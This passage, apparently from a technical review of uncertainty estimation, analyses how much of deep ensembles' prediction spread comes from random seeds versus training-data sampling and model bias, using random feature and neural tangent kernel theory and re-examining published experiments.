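The last column of the table is constant because, in random feature models with more features than examples and no ridge penalty, the average prediction over seeds at any input equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide model trained on the same data. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves this under mild conditions on the features, without assuming Gaussian inputs or taking limits.

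The variance over seeds is therefore the expected squared difference between one finite network's prediction and the infinitely wide network's prediction. Dern and colleagues conclude that the spread measures how much the prediction would change if the network had more capacity, which is neither a Bayesian nor a frequentist notion of uncertainty. With a small ridge penalty, the average over seeds still approximately equals the infinitely wide model's prediction.

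There is a special case in which the spread does have a Bayesian reading. If the features are Gaussian, the variance over seeds at input $x$ is

$$\frac{r^2(x)\,\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{w - n - 1}.$$

The factor $r^2(x)$ is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a prior directly on functions. It is small near the training inputs and large far from them. The factor $\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2$ measures the size and roughness of the function that the infinitely wide model fits to the labels, and it is the same at every $x$. The ensemble therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the Bayesian model, as it also did in Young's linear model.

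With more realistic features, the spread no longer matches the posterior variance. Dern and colleagues trained models with 200 ReLU features on six points and found that the two had substantially different shapes across the input range. (A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.) Their experiments with ordinary neural networks, on 12,000 California house prices, give the theory weaker support. The difference between a large ensemble and a single very wide network was substantial when the members were small and shrank past the threshold, but the change was less pronounced than with random features.

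### Very wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

Training the hidden layers too makes the problem much harder, but it becomes solvable again when the layers are extremely wide. Each weight then moves so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the weights.

The tool for this case is the *neural tangent kernel*, $K(x, x')$. It is the sum, over all weights, of the output's sensitivity to the weight at $x$ times its sensitivity to the same weight at $x'$. If $K(x, x')$ is large, a training step that raises the output at $x'$ also raises it at $x$. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel is the same for every seed and stays fixed throughout training.

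Let $u(x)$ be the output of the untrained network, $X$ the training inputs and $y$ their labels. Huang and colleagues show that the trained network predicts

$$h(x) = u(x) + A(x)\,\big(y - u(X)\big), \qquad A(x) = K(x, X)\,\big(K(X, X) + \lambda n I\big)^{-1}.$$

The difference $y - u(X)$ is the untrained network's error on each label. The row vector $A(x)$ converts these errors into a correction, which is added to the network's initial output at $x$. The constant $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values. The formula assumes squared error and training on all the data at once, in tiny steps, until convergence. Data order therefore has no effect, and the seed affects the result only through $u$.

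Now average over seeds, writing $\bar u$ for the average untrained output, and subtract:

$$h(x) - g_D(x) = \big(u(x) - \bar u(x)\big) - A(x)\,\big(u(X) - \bar u(X)\big).$$

The labels have cancelled. All members add the same quantity $A(x)\,y$ to their predictions, so it can't cause disagreement. If $C$ denotes the covariance of the untrained outputs, the variance over seeds is

$$v_D(x) = C(x, x) - 2A(x)\,C(X, x) + A(x)\,C(X, X)\,A(x)^\top.$$

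*Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) gives the same formula for $\lambda = 0$. The formula depends on the inputs, the architecture and the distribution of starting weights, but not on the labels.

A single training example is enough to see what this means. Suppose that the untrained outputs at the training input $x_1$ and the test input $x$ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Suppose also that $K(x_1, x_1) = 1$ and $K(x, x_1) = 0.8$, with no penalty. Then $A(x) = 0.8$, and the prediction is $u(x) + 0.8\,(y - u(x_1))$. One member might start with outputs of 0.5 at $x_1$ and 1.0 at $x$, and another with $-1.0$ and $-0.5$. After training, they predict $0.6 + 0.8y$ and $0.3 + 0.8y$. The difference is 0.3 whether $y$ is 1 or 1,000. Over all seeds, the variance is

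$$1 - 2(0.8)(0.8) + (0.8)^2 = 0.36.$$

If the correct label is 1 but someone types 1,000, the ensemble mean at $x$ moves from 0.8 to 800, while the spread stays at 0.36. At $x_1$, every member outputs exactly 1,000, so the spread there is zero.

Label noise has no effect on the spread either. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the label contributes a variance of $0.64\sigma^2$ to the ensemble mean at $x$, which can be arbitrarily large while the spread stays at 0.36. In the symmetric decomposition, $V_{P\varepsilon}$ and $V_{PX\varepsilon}$ are both zero. The training inputs do affect the spread. If $x$ were so far from $x_1$ that both the correlation and the kernel value were zero, the spread would be 1. The spread here measures distance from the training inputs.

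The scale of the spread depends on the initialization, as in Young's model, and also on the penalty. Setting $\lambda n = 1$ in the example halves $A(x)$ to 0.4 and raises the spread to 0.52, because the trained network keeps more of its random starting function.

The cancellation requires predictions that are linear in the labels, which squared error provides. The standard recipe for deep ensembles also trains a variance output, and classifiers minimise a logarithmic loss. In both cases the predictions depend nonlinearly on the labels, so the result is at best an approximation.

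### What changes at finite width

At infinite width, the spread vanishes in the random feature model but can stay at 0.36 in the kernel model. The models differ because of the untrained output $u$, which is zero in the random feature model. An ordinary network starts from a random function that training never entirely removes. One can remove that function by subtracting the untrained network's output from the network's predictions throughout training, which Adlam and Pennington call *centering*. An ensemble of infinitely wide centred networks has no spread.

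Real networks have finite width, and their kernel varies from seed to seed. Kobayashi and colleagues work out what this adds to the variance. The main part, from the random starting function, has the form given above. A second part comes from the random kernel alone and does depend on the labels, so doubling every label quadruples it. Further terms come from the kernel and the starting function together. All the terms that involve the random kernel shrink in proportion to one over the width. In their experiments on 100 images from standard datasets, these terms still made up a noticeable part of the variance in fairly wide networks.

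Increasing the width doesn't always reduce the spread smoothly. Adlam and Pennington repeated their analysis for the neural tangent kernel of a centred one-hidden-layer network. This network has about $w \times d$ weights and can fit its training data at widths far below the number of examples, $n$. Even so, $V_P$, $V_{PX}$ and $V_{PX\varepsilon}$ all had a second, finite peak slightly before $w = n$.

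When a network learns features, its hidden units adapt to the task and the kernel changes during training. This change depends on how far the network's predictions are from the labels, so the labels can affect the spread. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that for wide networks trained on squared error, this effect is at most of the same order as the kernel terms. Their argument assumes a limit on how much the kernel changes, which experiments support but which has not yet been proved.

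They also trained realistic networks with one source of randomness removed and used the spread to detect images unlike the training data. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that an unfamiliar image has a larger spread than a familiar one. For small networks trained on all of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested on pictures of clothing, the standard ensemble reached 0.974. Removing the kernel noise raised this to 0.988, while removing the starting function, whose contribution to the spread doesn't depend on the labels, lowered it to 0.924. For a large image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, removing the starting function improved detection on most test sets.

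### Larger members disagree less

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that bigger networks disagreed less. They had expected the opposite, as many people would, because bigger networks can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, varying both the width and the number of training images. On MNIST, with the training set held fixed, disagreement between members, measured by mutual information, fell as the networks grew, with no loss of accuracy.

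On CIFAR-10, mutual information formed a diagonal ridge when plotted against width and training set size. It was low for large networks trained on few images, where uncertainty should be highest. There, the members disagreed less about photographs of house numbers, which were not in their training data, than about ordinary test images, so using mutual information to detect unfamiliar images worked worse than guessing. Fellaji and Pennerath leave the cause open. The random feature model also has a diagonal ridge, along the line where the width equals the number of examples, but nobody has shown that the two ridges have the same cause.

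*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) reproduced the MNIST result and proposed an explanation that starts from the fact that averaging removes the differences between seeds. Kirsch grouped 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 into sub-ensembles, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, their average predictions necessarily disagreed less, and that disagreement became worse at detecting house numbers.

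Kirsch's hypothesis, *implicit ensembling*, is that a wide network behaves like such a group. A wide layer sums the contributions of many units, which may average away differences between seeds. For random features, Dern and colleagues come close to proving this. They show that past the threshold, an ensemble of $M$ models with $w$ features each makes nearly the same predictions as one model with $Mw$ features.

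For trained networks the evidence is less direct. Kirsch took one wide MNIST network and learned ten masks, each switching off a different set of its weights. The resulting sub-networks had almost as much mutual information as a real ensemble of ten networks of that width. But the procedure favored masks that differed from one another, so some disagreement was inevitable. Kirsch says the result is consistent with implicit ensembling but doesn't prove it.

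The neural tangent kernel theory predicts that the spread of ordinary networks falls with width towards a nonzero limit set by the random starting function. Kirsch also links the collapse to this kernel, arguing that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function whatever their starting weights, but by the formula above that is true only of centred networks.

The spread can shrink without becoming less useful. In Kirsch's MNIST experiment, the mutual information fell as width increased on both familiar and unfamiliar images, but it ranked unfamiliar images above familiar ones slightly more reliably. On CIFAR-10, however, Fellaji and Pennerath found regions where this ranking failed.

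Members can also agree too much even when they are not large. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds even lower mutual information in standard-sized networks that operate on graphs. The paper attributes this partly to smoothing, since graph networks blend information from neighbouring nodes and independently trained copies converge to very similar functions. When the test data differed from the training data and errors grew, the ensemble improved the log-likelihood loss by less than 3%.

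*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) defines spread as the members' average loss minus the loss of their pooled prediction, which is the counterpart of ambiguity for logarithmic loss. Across several families of language models, this spread fell slowly as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents between about 0.08 and 0.20. The error remaining after pooling fell faster, with exponents between 0.17 and 0.33. In one family whose members differ only in their seed, ten times as many parameters meant about 31% less spread and 42% less remaining error.

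As language models grow, the spread makes up a larger share of their reducible error, because they don't fit their training text exactly and extra parameters still reduce the errors that all ensemble members share. In the random feature model past its threshold, by contrast, the remaining error is constant and the spread's share of the total goes to zero. The exact share for language models of a given size is less certain, because computing it requires an estimate of the loss that a perfect model of the text would have.

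## The variance from the training sample: estimates and measurements

Measuring data-sampling variance requires other training sets of the same size from the same population, or reasonable approximations of them, and at least one new network trained on each. Researchers who have done this have mostly found that the random seed contributes more variance than the training sample. How much more depends on how they obtained the other datasets, and some of the published figures need to be corrected before they can be used.

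### A grid of datasets and seeds

If we train $r$ networks with different seeds on each of several datasets, we can compute both variances from their definitions, with one correction. Each dataset's average prediction covers only $r$ seeds, so it still contains some seed noise. As with the mean of an ensemble, this noise adds $1/r$ of the procedural variance to the variance of the averages, and we have to subtract it. If the procedural variance is 0.04, the data-sampling variance is 0.02 and $r = 5$, the uncorrected estimate of the data-sampling variance is 0.028, which is 40% too high. With two seeds per dataset, it is 0.04, twice the true value.

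Jiménez and colleagues call the distribution of predictions over all datasets and seeds the *reference distribution*. They argue that only this kind of repeated sampling, real or approximate, can separate the two variances, and that researchers should test new uncertainty methods against it. The number of models to train is the number of datasets times the number of seeds. With 20 datasets, the estimate of the variance between datasets is still rough, with a standard error of about a third of its value.

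Fresh datasets are easy to get if the data come from a simulator or a known formula. The only error in the estimate is then sampling error, but the estimate applies only to the simulated problem.

One can cut a very large real dataset into disjoint subsets and treat each as a separate sample. The subsets are independent but small. Cutting a dataset into 100 parts gives the variance of networks trained on a hundredth of the data, which are also less accurate. Dividing that variance by 100 would give the exact variance at full size for a plain average, but for a neural network this scaling is an assumption.

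### The bootstrap

Most people have one dataset, which is too small to split. The bootstrap treats this dataset as if it were the population, repeatedly drawing $n$ examples from it with replacement and retraining on each draw. For the average of $n$ house prices with sample variance $s^2$, the resampled averages have variance $s^2/n$, which is the textbook estimate of the average's variance across fresh samples. Statisticians have proved similar results for many estimators that depend smoothly on the data.

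Drawing with replacement gives each example a whole-number weight. About 37% of the examples get a weight of zero, and the weights have mean 1 and variance close to 1. Another version draws the weights from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers with a fixed sum. Scaled to mean 1, these weights also have variance close to 1, so both methods give nearly the same answer for an average. Jain and Bates prefer Dirichlet weights for neural networks because every example stays in the training set.

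Neither version can add examples that are missing from the original sample. Suppose one house in a thousand is a houseboat. A sample of 1,000 houses then has a 37% chance of containing none, and if it has none, neither does any resample. None of the bootstrapped networks will then have trained on a houseboat, although a fresh sample might well have included some.

Resampling also makes the members worse. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw this when they tried bagging, and *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) warns that a bagged ensemble can be less accurate than one network trained on all the data. The usual explanation was that a resample leaves out too many examples. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested this in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?* by adjusting for the share of distinct examples. They found that bootstrapped ensembles still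 had no advantage over simpler baselines, and questioned whether randomizing the data is a useful source of uncertainty.

Their experiments used small ensembles on problems with little noise and scored predictions one input at a time. Such scores measure whether the average is accurate and the confidence suitable, not whether the spread matches how much predictions would vary across fresh training samples. An ensemble could estimate that variance well and still predict worse than other methods. The result is therefore a good reason not to use a bootstrapped ensemble for prediction, but a weaker reason not to use one to estimate this variance. A user with enough compute to train both could take the prediction from networks trained on the full data and the error bar from networks trained on resamples.

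### Cross-validation folds

Some practitioners already have networks trained on different data because they used cross-validation to test their model. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the data into five parts, or folds, and train five networks, each on all the data except a different fold. The disagreement between the five networks is not necessarily a good estimate of both variances together, even though it can look like one.

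For a plain average, one can calculate how much of the sampling variance the folds capture. If $\bar y$ is the average of all $n$ values and $\bar y_k$ the average of fold $k$, the average without that fold is $(5\bar y - \bar y_k)/4$, so the five averages differ only a quarter as much as the fold averages do. The fold averages have variance $5\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single value. The variance among the five is therefore $5/16$ of $\sigma^2/n$, the variance of the average between fresh samples of size $n$. It is smaller because any two of the training sets share three quarters of their examples.

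Statisticians correct this for the average by multiplying by 3.2, in a method called the jackknife. Neural networks trained on different folds usually differ in their seeds too, so the same correction would also multiply the seed variance by 3.2. The disagreement between folds combines all of the seed variance with a fraction of the sampling variance, and five networks are too few to separate them.

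This mixture is common in medical image segmentation, where a network outlines organs or tumours in a scan. The standard software, nnU-Net, trains five cross-validation networks by default and averages their predictions. Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, audited 14 segmentation studies from 2020 to 2025. Ten described their method as a deep ensemble, but seven of those ten trained their networks on different folds.

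Kirscher and colleagues then compared five folds with five seeds on three image collections that several experts had outlined independently: 19 pelvic MRI scans, 89 CT scans and 749 photographs of the retina. The two kinds of ensemble drew outlines of nearly the same accuracy. The seed ensembles were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence was closer to the share of pixels they got right. Their average gap was 16.7 percentage points on the MRI scans, 18.3 on the CT scans and 17.9 on the retinas, compared with 19.3, 19.6 and 19.9 for the fold ensembles. Seed disagreement also seemed slightly better at picking out badly outlined images, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The fold ensembles' uncertainty matched the disagreement between experts a little better on the CT scans (a correlation of 0.503 against 0.492) and on the retinas (0.737 against 0.729).

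Kirscher and colleagues recommend seed ensembles for calibration and for detecting failures. They regard the effect of the missing folds as contaminating epistemic uncertainty. But if epistemic uncertainty means all reducible error, it includes variation due to the training sample, which a seed ensemble leaves out. The comparison can't show which ensemble captures more of the reducible error, partly because the seed members had 25% more training data than the fold members. Training five seeds on one fixed 80% of the data would have separated the effect of varying the training sample from the effect of its size. Seed ensembles also require more computation in this setting, since most groups train the cross-validation networks anyway.

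### Confidence intervals from four networks

A proper bootstrap of an ensemble, with 50 resamples and five seeds for each, requires 250 networks. Huang and colleagues get a confidence interval from as few as four. Their predictor uses one extra network to subtract the effect of the starting weights, so two such predictors trained on different data differ only because of the data.

They offer two ways to get the different data. In *batching*, they split the dataset into two or more disjoint parts and build the predictor on each. In the *cheap bootstrap*, they build it once on the original data and at least once on a resample. Both methods need at least two predictors, or four networks. A variance estimated from only two predictors is extremely uncertain, so the 95% interval multiplies the estimated standard error by 12.7 instead of the usual 1.96.

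Huang and colleagues tested the intervals in 16 synthetic settings, drawing 100 new training sets in each. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 95 to 99% of cases with batching and in 97 to 100% with the cheap bootstrap, whose intervals were wider. They recommend batching only for large datasets, because it trains each network on only part of the data. The theory requires very wide networks trained on squared error and assumes that approximation error is negligible.

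### Measured variance on a curve and on taxi trips

Jiménez and colleagues estimated a reference distribution for two regression problems and compared it with the spread of a deep ensemble. The first problem has a known formula:

$$y = \sin\!\left(\frac{1}{5(x+0.16)^3}\right) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = x^4.$$

For small $x$ the curve oscillates quickly and has almost no noise, while for large $x$ it is smooth and noisy. To get the reference distribution, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained 10 networks on each. These networks had four hidden layers of 100 units. Their deep ensemble had 10 members, and they also trained a bootstrapped ensemble in which each member was trained on 60% of the data. The table gives the variances of the predictions, averaged over the test inputs.

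| | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution (seed and data) | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.006 | 0.003 |

The spread of the deep ensemble is 17% of the reference variance with 100 examples and 31% with 500. Jiménez and colleagues conclude that deep ensembles capture only the procedural variance and miss the variance from the data.

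The missing data-sampling variance can't explain the whole gap. They also report that procedural variance is larger than data-sampling variance at almost every input on this problem. If that holds for the averages in the table, the procedural variance with 100 examples is at least 0.0205, and an ensemble that captured it should have had about three times the spread. The data-sampling variance is then at most 0.0205, so at least 40% of the 0.034 gap must have another cause.

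The training settings could plausibly explain the discrepancy. The reference networks trained for 500 epochs (passes through the data). For the ensemble, Jiménez and colleagues list 50, 250 and 500 epochs, and they tuned each method's settings separately. They note that stopping early is a form of regularization and tends to reduce the variance of predictions. The ensemble's average predictions were also further from the true curve than the reference networks' (0.147 against 0.084 with 100 examples), as one would expect if its networks had trained less. This evidence is not conclusive, because in the kernel model a penalty that kept networks near their starting weights raised the spread. Only a rerun with matched settings would show whether the training settings are responsible.

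The bootstrapped ensemble is also puzzling, because its spread was slightly smaller than the deep ensemble's. It should have been larger, since the bootstrapped members differ in both seed and data and each has fewer examples to learn from. The standard deviations reported with 100 examples, 0.008 for the bootstrapped ensemble and 0.011 for the deep ensemble, are larger than the spreads, so the order may be due to chance. I would conclude little more from this table than that the spread fell well short of the reference variance.

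A reference distribution can also reveal a spread that is too large. Jiménez and colleagues tested two approximations to Bayesian inference. With 100 examples, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a variance of 2.1 and the Laplace approximation gave 4.2, about 50 and 100 times the reference variance. The paper advises users to treat estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds on the reducible error, but doing so would be unsafe for these two methods.

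The second problem uses real data to predict the logarithm of the duration of a New York taxi trip from 14 features. Jiménez and colleagues split 1.2 million trips into 100 disjoint subsets of 12,067 and trained five networks on each. They trained the deep ensemble on 1% of the trips, so its sample is the same size as each subset.

The numbers are more consistent in this case. The published differences imply a total variance of 0.0129 and a procedural variance of 0.0096, which leaves 0.0033 due to the data. The deep ensemble's spread was 0.0083, or 86% of the procedural variance and 64% of the total. The bootstrapped ensemble's spread was again no larger, at 0.0082.

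With only five seeds per subset, the correction for leftover seed noise matters. If Jiménez and colleagues computed both variances by dividing by the number of networks, the corrected procedural variance is 0.0096 × 5/4 = 0.0120. A fifth of that, 0.0024, is seed noise in the part attributed to the data, so the data-sampling variance drops from 0.0033 to 0.0009, or 7% of the total. If they had already made the correction, the sample's share is 26%. In both cases the seed accounts for most of the variance, at least for networks trained on about 12,000 trips.

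### Seeds against reweighted data in classifiers

Jain and Bates asked the same question about classifiers and drew a more favourable conclusion. Their argument starts with a theorem about mutual information. When predictions vary only a little, the mutual information is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\mathbb{E}[p_k]},$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. A method that gets the variance of the predictions right therefore gets the mutual information right too. Jain and Bates prove that, as the dataset grows, the ratio between the bootstrap's mutual information and the Bayesian one tends to 1. The proof assumes that the model is well specified and that the data can identify its true parameters.

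They then split the bootstrap's mutual information into a seed part and a resampling part, using the counterpart of the law of total variance given earlier. For each task they made $B$ reweighted copies of the dataset with Dirichlet weights and trained $B$ networks on each copy. They also trained an ordinary deep ensemble of $B$ networks on the original data. With $B = 10$, this takes 110 networks.

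The four tasks were CIFAR-10, ImageNet with its images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, ISIC (900 photographs of skin lesions) and AG News (120,000 news articles). For ISIC and AG News, the researchers built on pretrained networks. For each task, they fitted a line through the origin to the test inputs, whose slope gives the typical ratio of two quantities.

| Dataset | $B$ | Resampling part ÷ seed part | The same minus $1/B$ | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble and seed part |
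|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| ISIC | 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| AG News | 10 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The fourth column is not in the paper. It removes the leftover seed noise, which adds roughly $1/B$ to the ratio when disagreement is small. The correction strengthens Jain and Bates's finding by raising the seed part's share of the bootstrap's mutual information from the published 65 to 83% to between 69 and 90%.

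The deep ensemble's mutual information closely matches the seed part in size and in how it ranks the test inputs, though it is somewhat smaller in all four tasks. The difference probably arises because reweighting leaves the networks with less information, and the seed matters more when there is less data. For estimating an average, using Dirichlet weights reduces precision about as much as discarding half the sample.

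Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate of epistemic uncertainty, while Jiménez and colleagues call the same methods fundamentally incomplete. The two papers hardly disagree on the measurements. The seed accounts for 74 to 93% of the variance in the taxi data, depending on the correction, which is close to the range for the classifiers, and Jain and Bates cite an earlier version of the other paper as support. The papers disagree mostly because they compare the spread with different quantities. Jain and Bates use the total variation over seeds and reweighted datasets, while Jiménez and colleagues use the whole gap to the truth, including bias. Both conclusions can hold, because the spread can make up most of that variation and still be a small part of the gap.

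However, the theorem doesn't support the claim to have captured a majority. It assumes that each reweighted dataset has a single best setting of the parameters and that training finds it. The seed would then have no effect, as in ordinary linear regression, so the resampling part would be the whole mutual information and a deep ensemble would capture none of it. In the experiments the seed part is the larger one, so these networks don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the seed part estimates the Bayesian quantity. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful for deep networks, but the problem goes further, because the seed part they want to justify would be zero if the theorem's assumptions held.

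The experiments still show that, in these tasks, changing the seed altered the predictions more than reweighting the data did. This need not hold elsewhere. In the random feature model, very wide networks have almost no seed variance, and in the kernel model, label noise adds to the data-sampling variance without changing the spread. Among the four classification tasks, the resampling part's share was largest on ISIC, which has by far the smallest dataset.

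### Reweighting a network that fits every example

Dirichlet weights may also understate the data-sampling variance, because they keep every example in the training set and a large enough network can fit every example whatever its weight.

Young's linear model with more weights than examples makes the problem exact. Give example $i$ a positive weight $\xi_i$ and minimise

$$\sum_i \xi_i\,(y_i - w^\top x_i)^2.$$

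The loss is zero only if the model fits every label, whatever the values of $\xi_i$. Reweighting also doesn't change the directions in which gradient descent can move the parameters, so training ends at the same solution as without the weights. Two networks with the same seed therefore end up identical even if their data are weighted differently. The bootstrap estimate of the data-sampling variance would then be zero, although a fresh sample would change the predictions. Ordinary resampling avoids this failure because an example with a weight of zero drops out, which changes the solution.

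Infinitely wide networks behave in the same way when they train without a penalty. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the weights do matter. If $W$ is the diagonal matrix of weights, scaled to mean 1, the correction that the network applies at $x$ uses

$$A(x) = K(x,X)\,\big(K(X,X) + \lambda n W^{-1}\big)^{-1},$$

so the network fits heavily weighted examples more closely. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, $W$ disappears from the formula.

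Classifiers minimise a logarithmic loss, which never quite reaches zero, but experiments show a similar effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, used weight ratios of up to 256 to 1. The weights clearly affected the result early in training, but with enough further training, the result was indistinguishable from unweighted training for most of the ratios. L2 regularization, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explain theoretically why the influence of the weights fades once a network can separate the training classes. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalization, which rescales the signals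 inside a network, also restores part of the effect, but the amount depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

How badly this affects Jain and Bates's results depends on how long they trained. They trained fairly briefly, for 15 epochs on CIFAR-10 and ISIC, 40 on ImageNet and 3 on AG News. The weights evidently still had an effect, because reweighting the data lowered the accuracy of single networks from 0.83 to 0.80 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.55 to 0.51 on ImageNet. So their estimate of the resampling part is probably too small, but it hasn't shrunk to near zero.

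The bias would have to be large to overturn the main finding. For the true resampling part to equal the seed part, it would have to be about nine times the corrected figure on CIFAR-10 and a little more than twice the corrected figure on ISIC. Repeating the experiment with ordinary resampling would be a useful check. Jain and Bates's theorem covers that version too, though dropping examples itself reduces accuracy.

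### More members or more data

Based on the size of the seed part, Jain and Bates suggest that training a bigger ensemble may be a better way to reduce uncertainty than collecting more data. But averaging over a moderate number of members $m$ already removes most of the seed part, and more data also reduces it. Jiménez and colleagues found that both variances fell as they increased the sample size on the synthetic curve.

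Jain and Bates's own ratios show the first problem. Averaging ten members leaves about a tenth of the seed part of the variance in the ensemble's mean. On CIFAR-10, the corrected resampling part is 0.11 of the original seed part, so the two remaining contributions are about equal. On AG News and ISIC, the resampling part is three to four and a half times the remaining seed part. On ImageNet, with four members, the two are equal again. So at the ensemble sizes they used, adding members can remove at most about half of the remaining variance.

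Their accuracy figures are also mixed. Averaging ten members raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0.83 to 0.89, but left it at 0.94 on AG News and left the ISIC score at 0.81. On ImageNet, four members trained on reweighted data reached 0.55, the same as a single network trained on the original data.

Huang and colleagues varied both the number of networks and the number of training examples, so their experiments allow a more direct test. The table shows their mean squared errors, in thousandths, for the task with eight input dimensions. The last two columns are for their predictor that behaves like an infinite ensemble.

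| Training examples | One network | Five networks | Infinite ensemble | Share of one network's error that averaging can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.07 | 2.73 | 2.54 | 38% |
| 256 | 2.13 | 1.34 | 1.05 | 51% |
| 512 | 1.36 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 1,024 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 76% |

Starting from 128 examples, doubling the data reduces a single network's error to 2.13, which is lower than the error of an infinite ensemble trained on the original data. Starting from 256, doubling the data works about as well as training five networks, and from 512, training five networks works better. The part of the error that averaging removes falls from 1.53 to 0.65 as the data grows, but the rest falls much faster. At the other input dimensions, the share of the error that averaging removes also rises, from between 34 and 45% at 128 examples to between 76 and 87% at 1,024.

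These labels contain almost no noise. If they were noisy, more of the error would come from the sample, and an ensemble would start to beat new data later. Jain and Bates's advice is good for someone with a large, clean dataset and a single network, but new data is likely to help more if they have only a few hundred examples or already have ten ensemble members.

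## Model bias and why the spread does not register it

Training more members removes the procedural variance, and collecting more data reduces both variances. The squared bias can remain after both steps, whether it comes from the model class or from regularization and finite data.

### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Suppose that $y = x^2 + \varepsilon$, where the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the noise has variance 0.01. The learner fits a straight line by least squares. The parabola is symmetric, so a slope doesn't help, and the best line is the constant 1/3, the average of $x^2$. Its mean squared distance from the truth is

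$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\Big(x^2 - \frac{1}{3}\Big)^2 dx = \frac{1}{5} - \frac{1}{9} = \frac{4}{45} \approx 0.089.$$

This is the squared bias, averaged over the inputs. The squared bias is zero at $x = \pm 0.58$, where the line crosses the curve, 0.11 in the middle, and 0.44 at the ends.

Training converges to the same line from every seed, as in any ordinary linear regression, so the spread is zero at every input. At $x = 1$, all members predict about 0.33, but the true value is 1.

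The table shows what happens as the dataset grows. It also includes the posterior variance from a Bayesian straight-line fit with a flat prior and known noise variance. The two variances are large-sample approximations, averaged over the inputs.

| Examples | Spread over seeds | Posterior variance | Data-sampling variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0025 | 0.089 |
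| 1,000 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.00025 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.000002 | 0.000025 | 0.089 |

With 100 examples, the bias already makes up 97% of the reducible error. A perfect estimate of the data-sampling variance would raise the reported uncertainty from zero to 0.0025 and still miss nearly all of the error.

The Bayesian does no better, and this is a general result. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) show in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that when the model class excludes the truth, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to it in Kullback-Leibler divergence. With Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the closest line is the least-squares line, so the Bayesian becomes certain of the constant 1/3. The result needs technical conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* where the usual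 condition on the prior is not enough. Fitting a line is a simple case because its log-likelihood is concave. For such models, Brunel (2026) proves in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* that the posterior approaches a normal distribution whether or not the model is correct.

In the table, the posterior variance is also about twelve times smaller than the data-sampling variance. The two would agree in large samples if the true function were a line, but misspecification breaks this agreement, according to the review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022). The Bayesian formula here accounts only for noise in the outcomes, but when the true function is curved, the fitted line also depends on which inputs are sampled.

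A model can misspecify the noise as well as the mean. Kato, Tax and Loog (2023), in *A View on Model Misspecification in Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a car approaching a fork in the road and a model that predicts its direction as a single Gaussian. If half the drivers go left (−1) and half go right (+1), the best Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1. Both match the true values, so the squared bias is zero, but the Gaussian puts its highest density between the lanes, where nobody should drive. The members of a Gaussian ensemble can agree perfectly on this prediction. As Kato and colleagues point out, the members come from the same model class, so their disagreement does not reflect misspecification.

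### Estimation bias in flexible networks

A neural network can fit a parabola, and Jiménez and colleagues accept that approximation error is negligible for many deep networks. Kato and colleagues are less confident. A theorem states that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the right function, and the number of units needed may be impractical. Estimation bias can arise whether or not approximation error is negligible.

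Finite data alone can cause bias. Suppose a learner sees noise-free points on the parabola and joins neighbouring points with straight segments. With enough segments, the resulting function can get as close to the parabola as one likes. But whichever points the sample contains, every segment lies above the curve between its endpoints, so averaging over datasets doesn't remove the error. Between two points a distance $d$ apart, the prediction is too high by $d^2/6$ on average. This bias shrinks as the points get closer together, whereas the bias of the straight line stays at 4/45 however many points there are.

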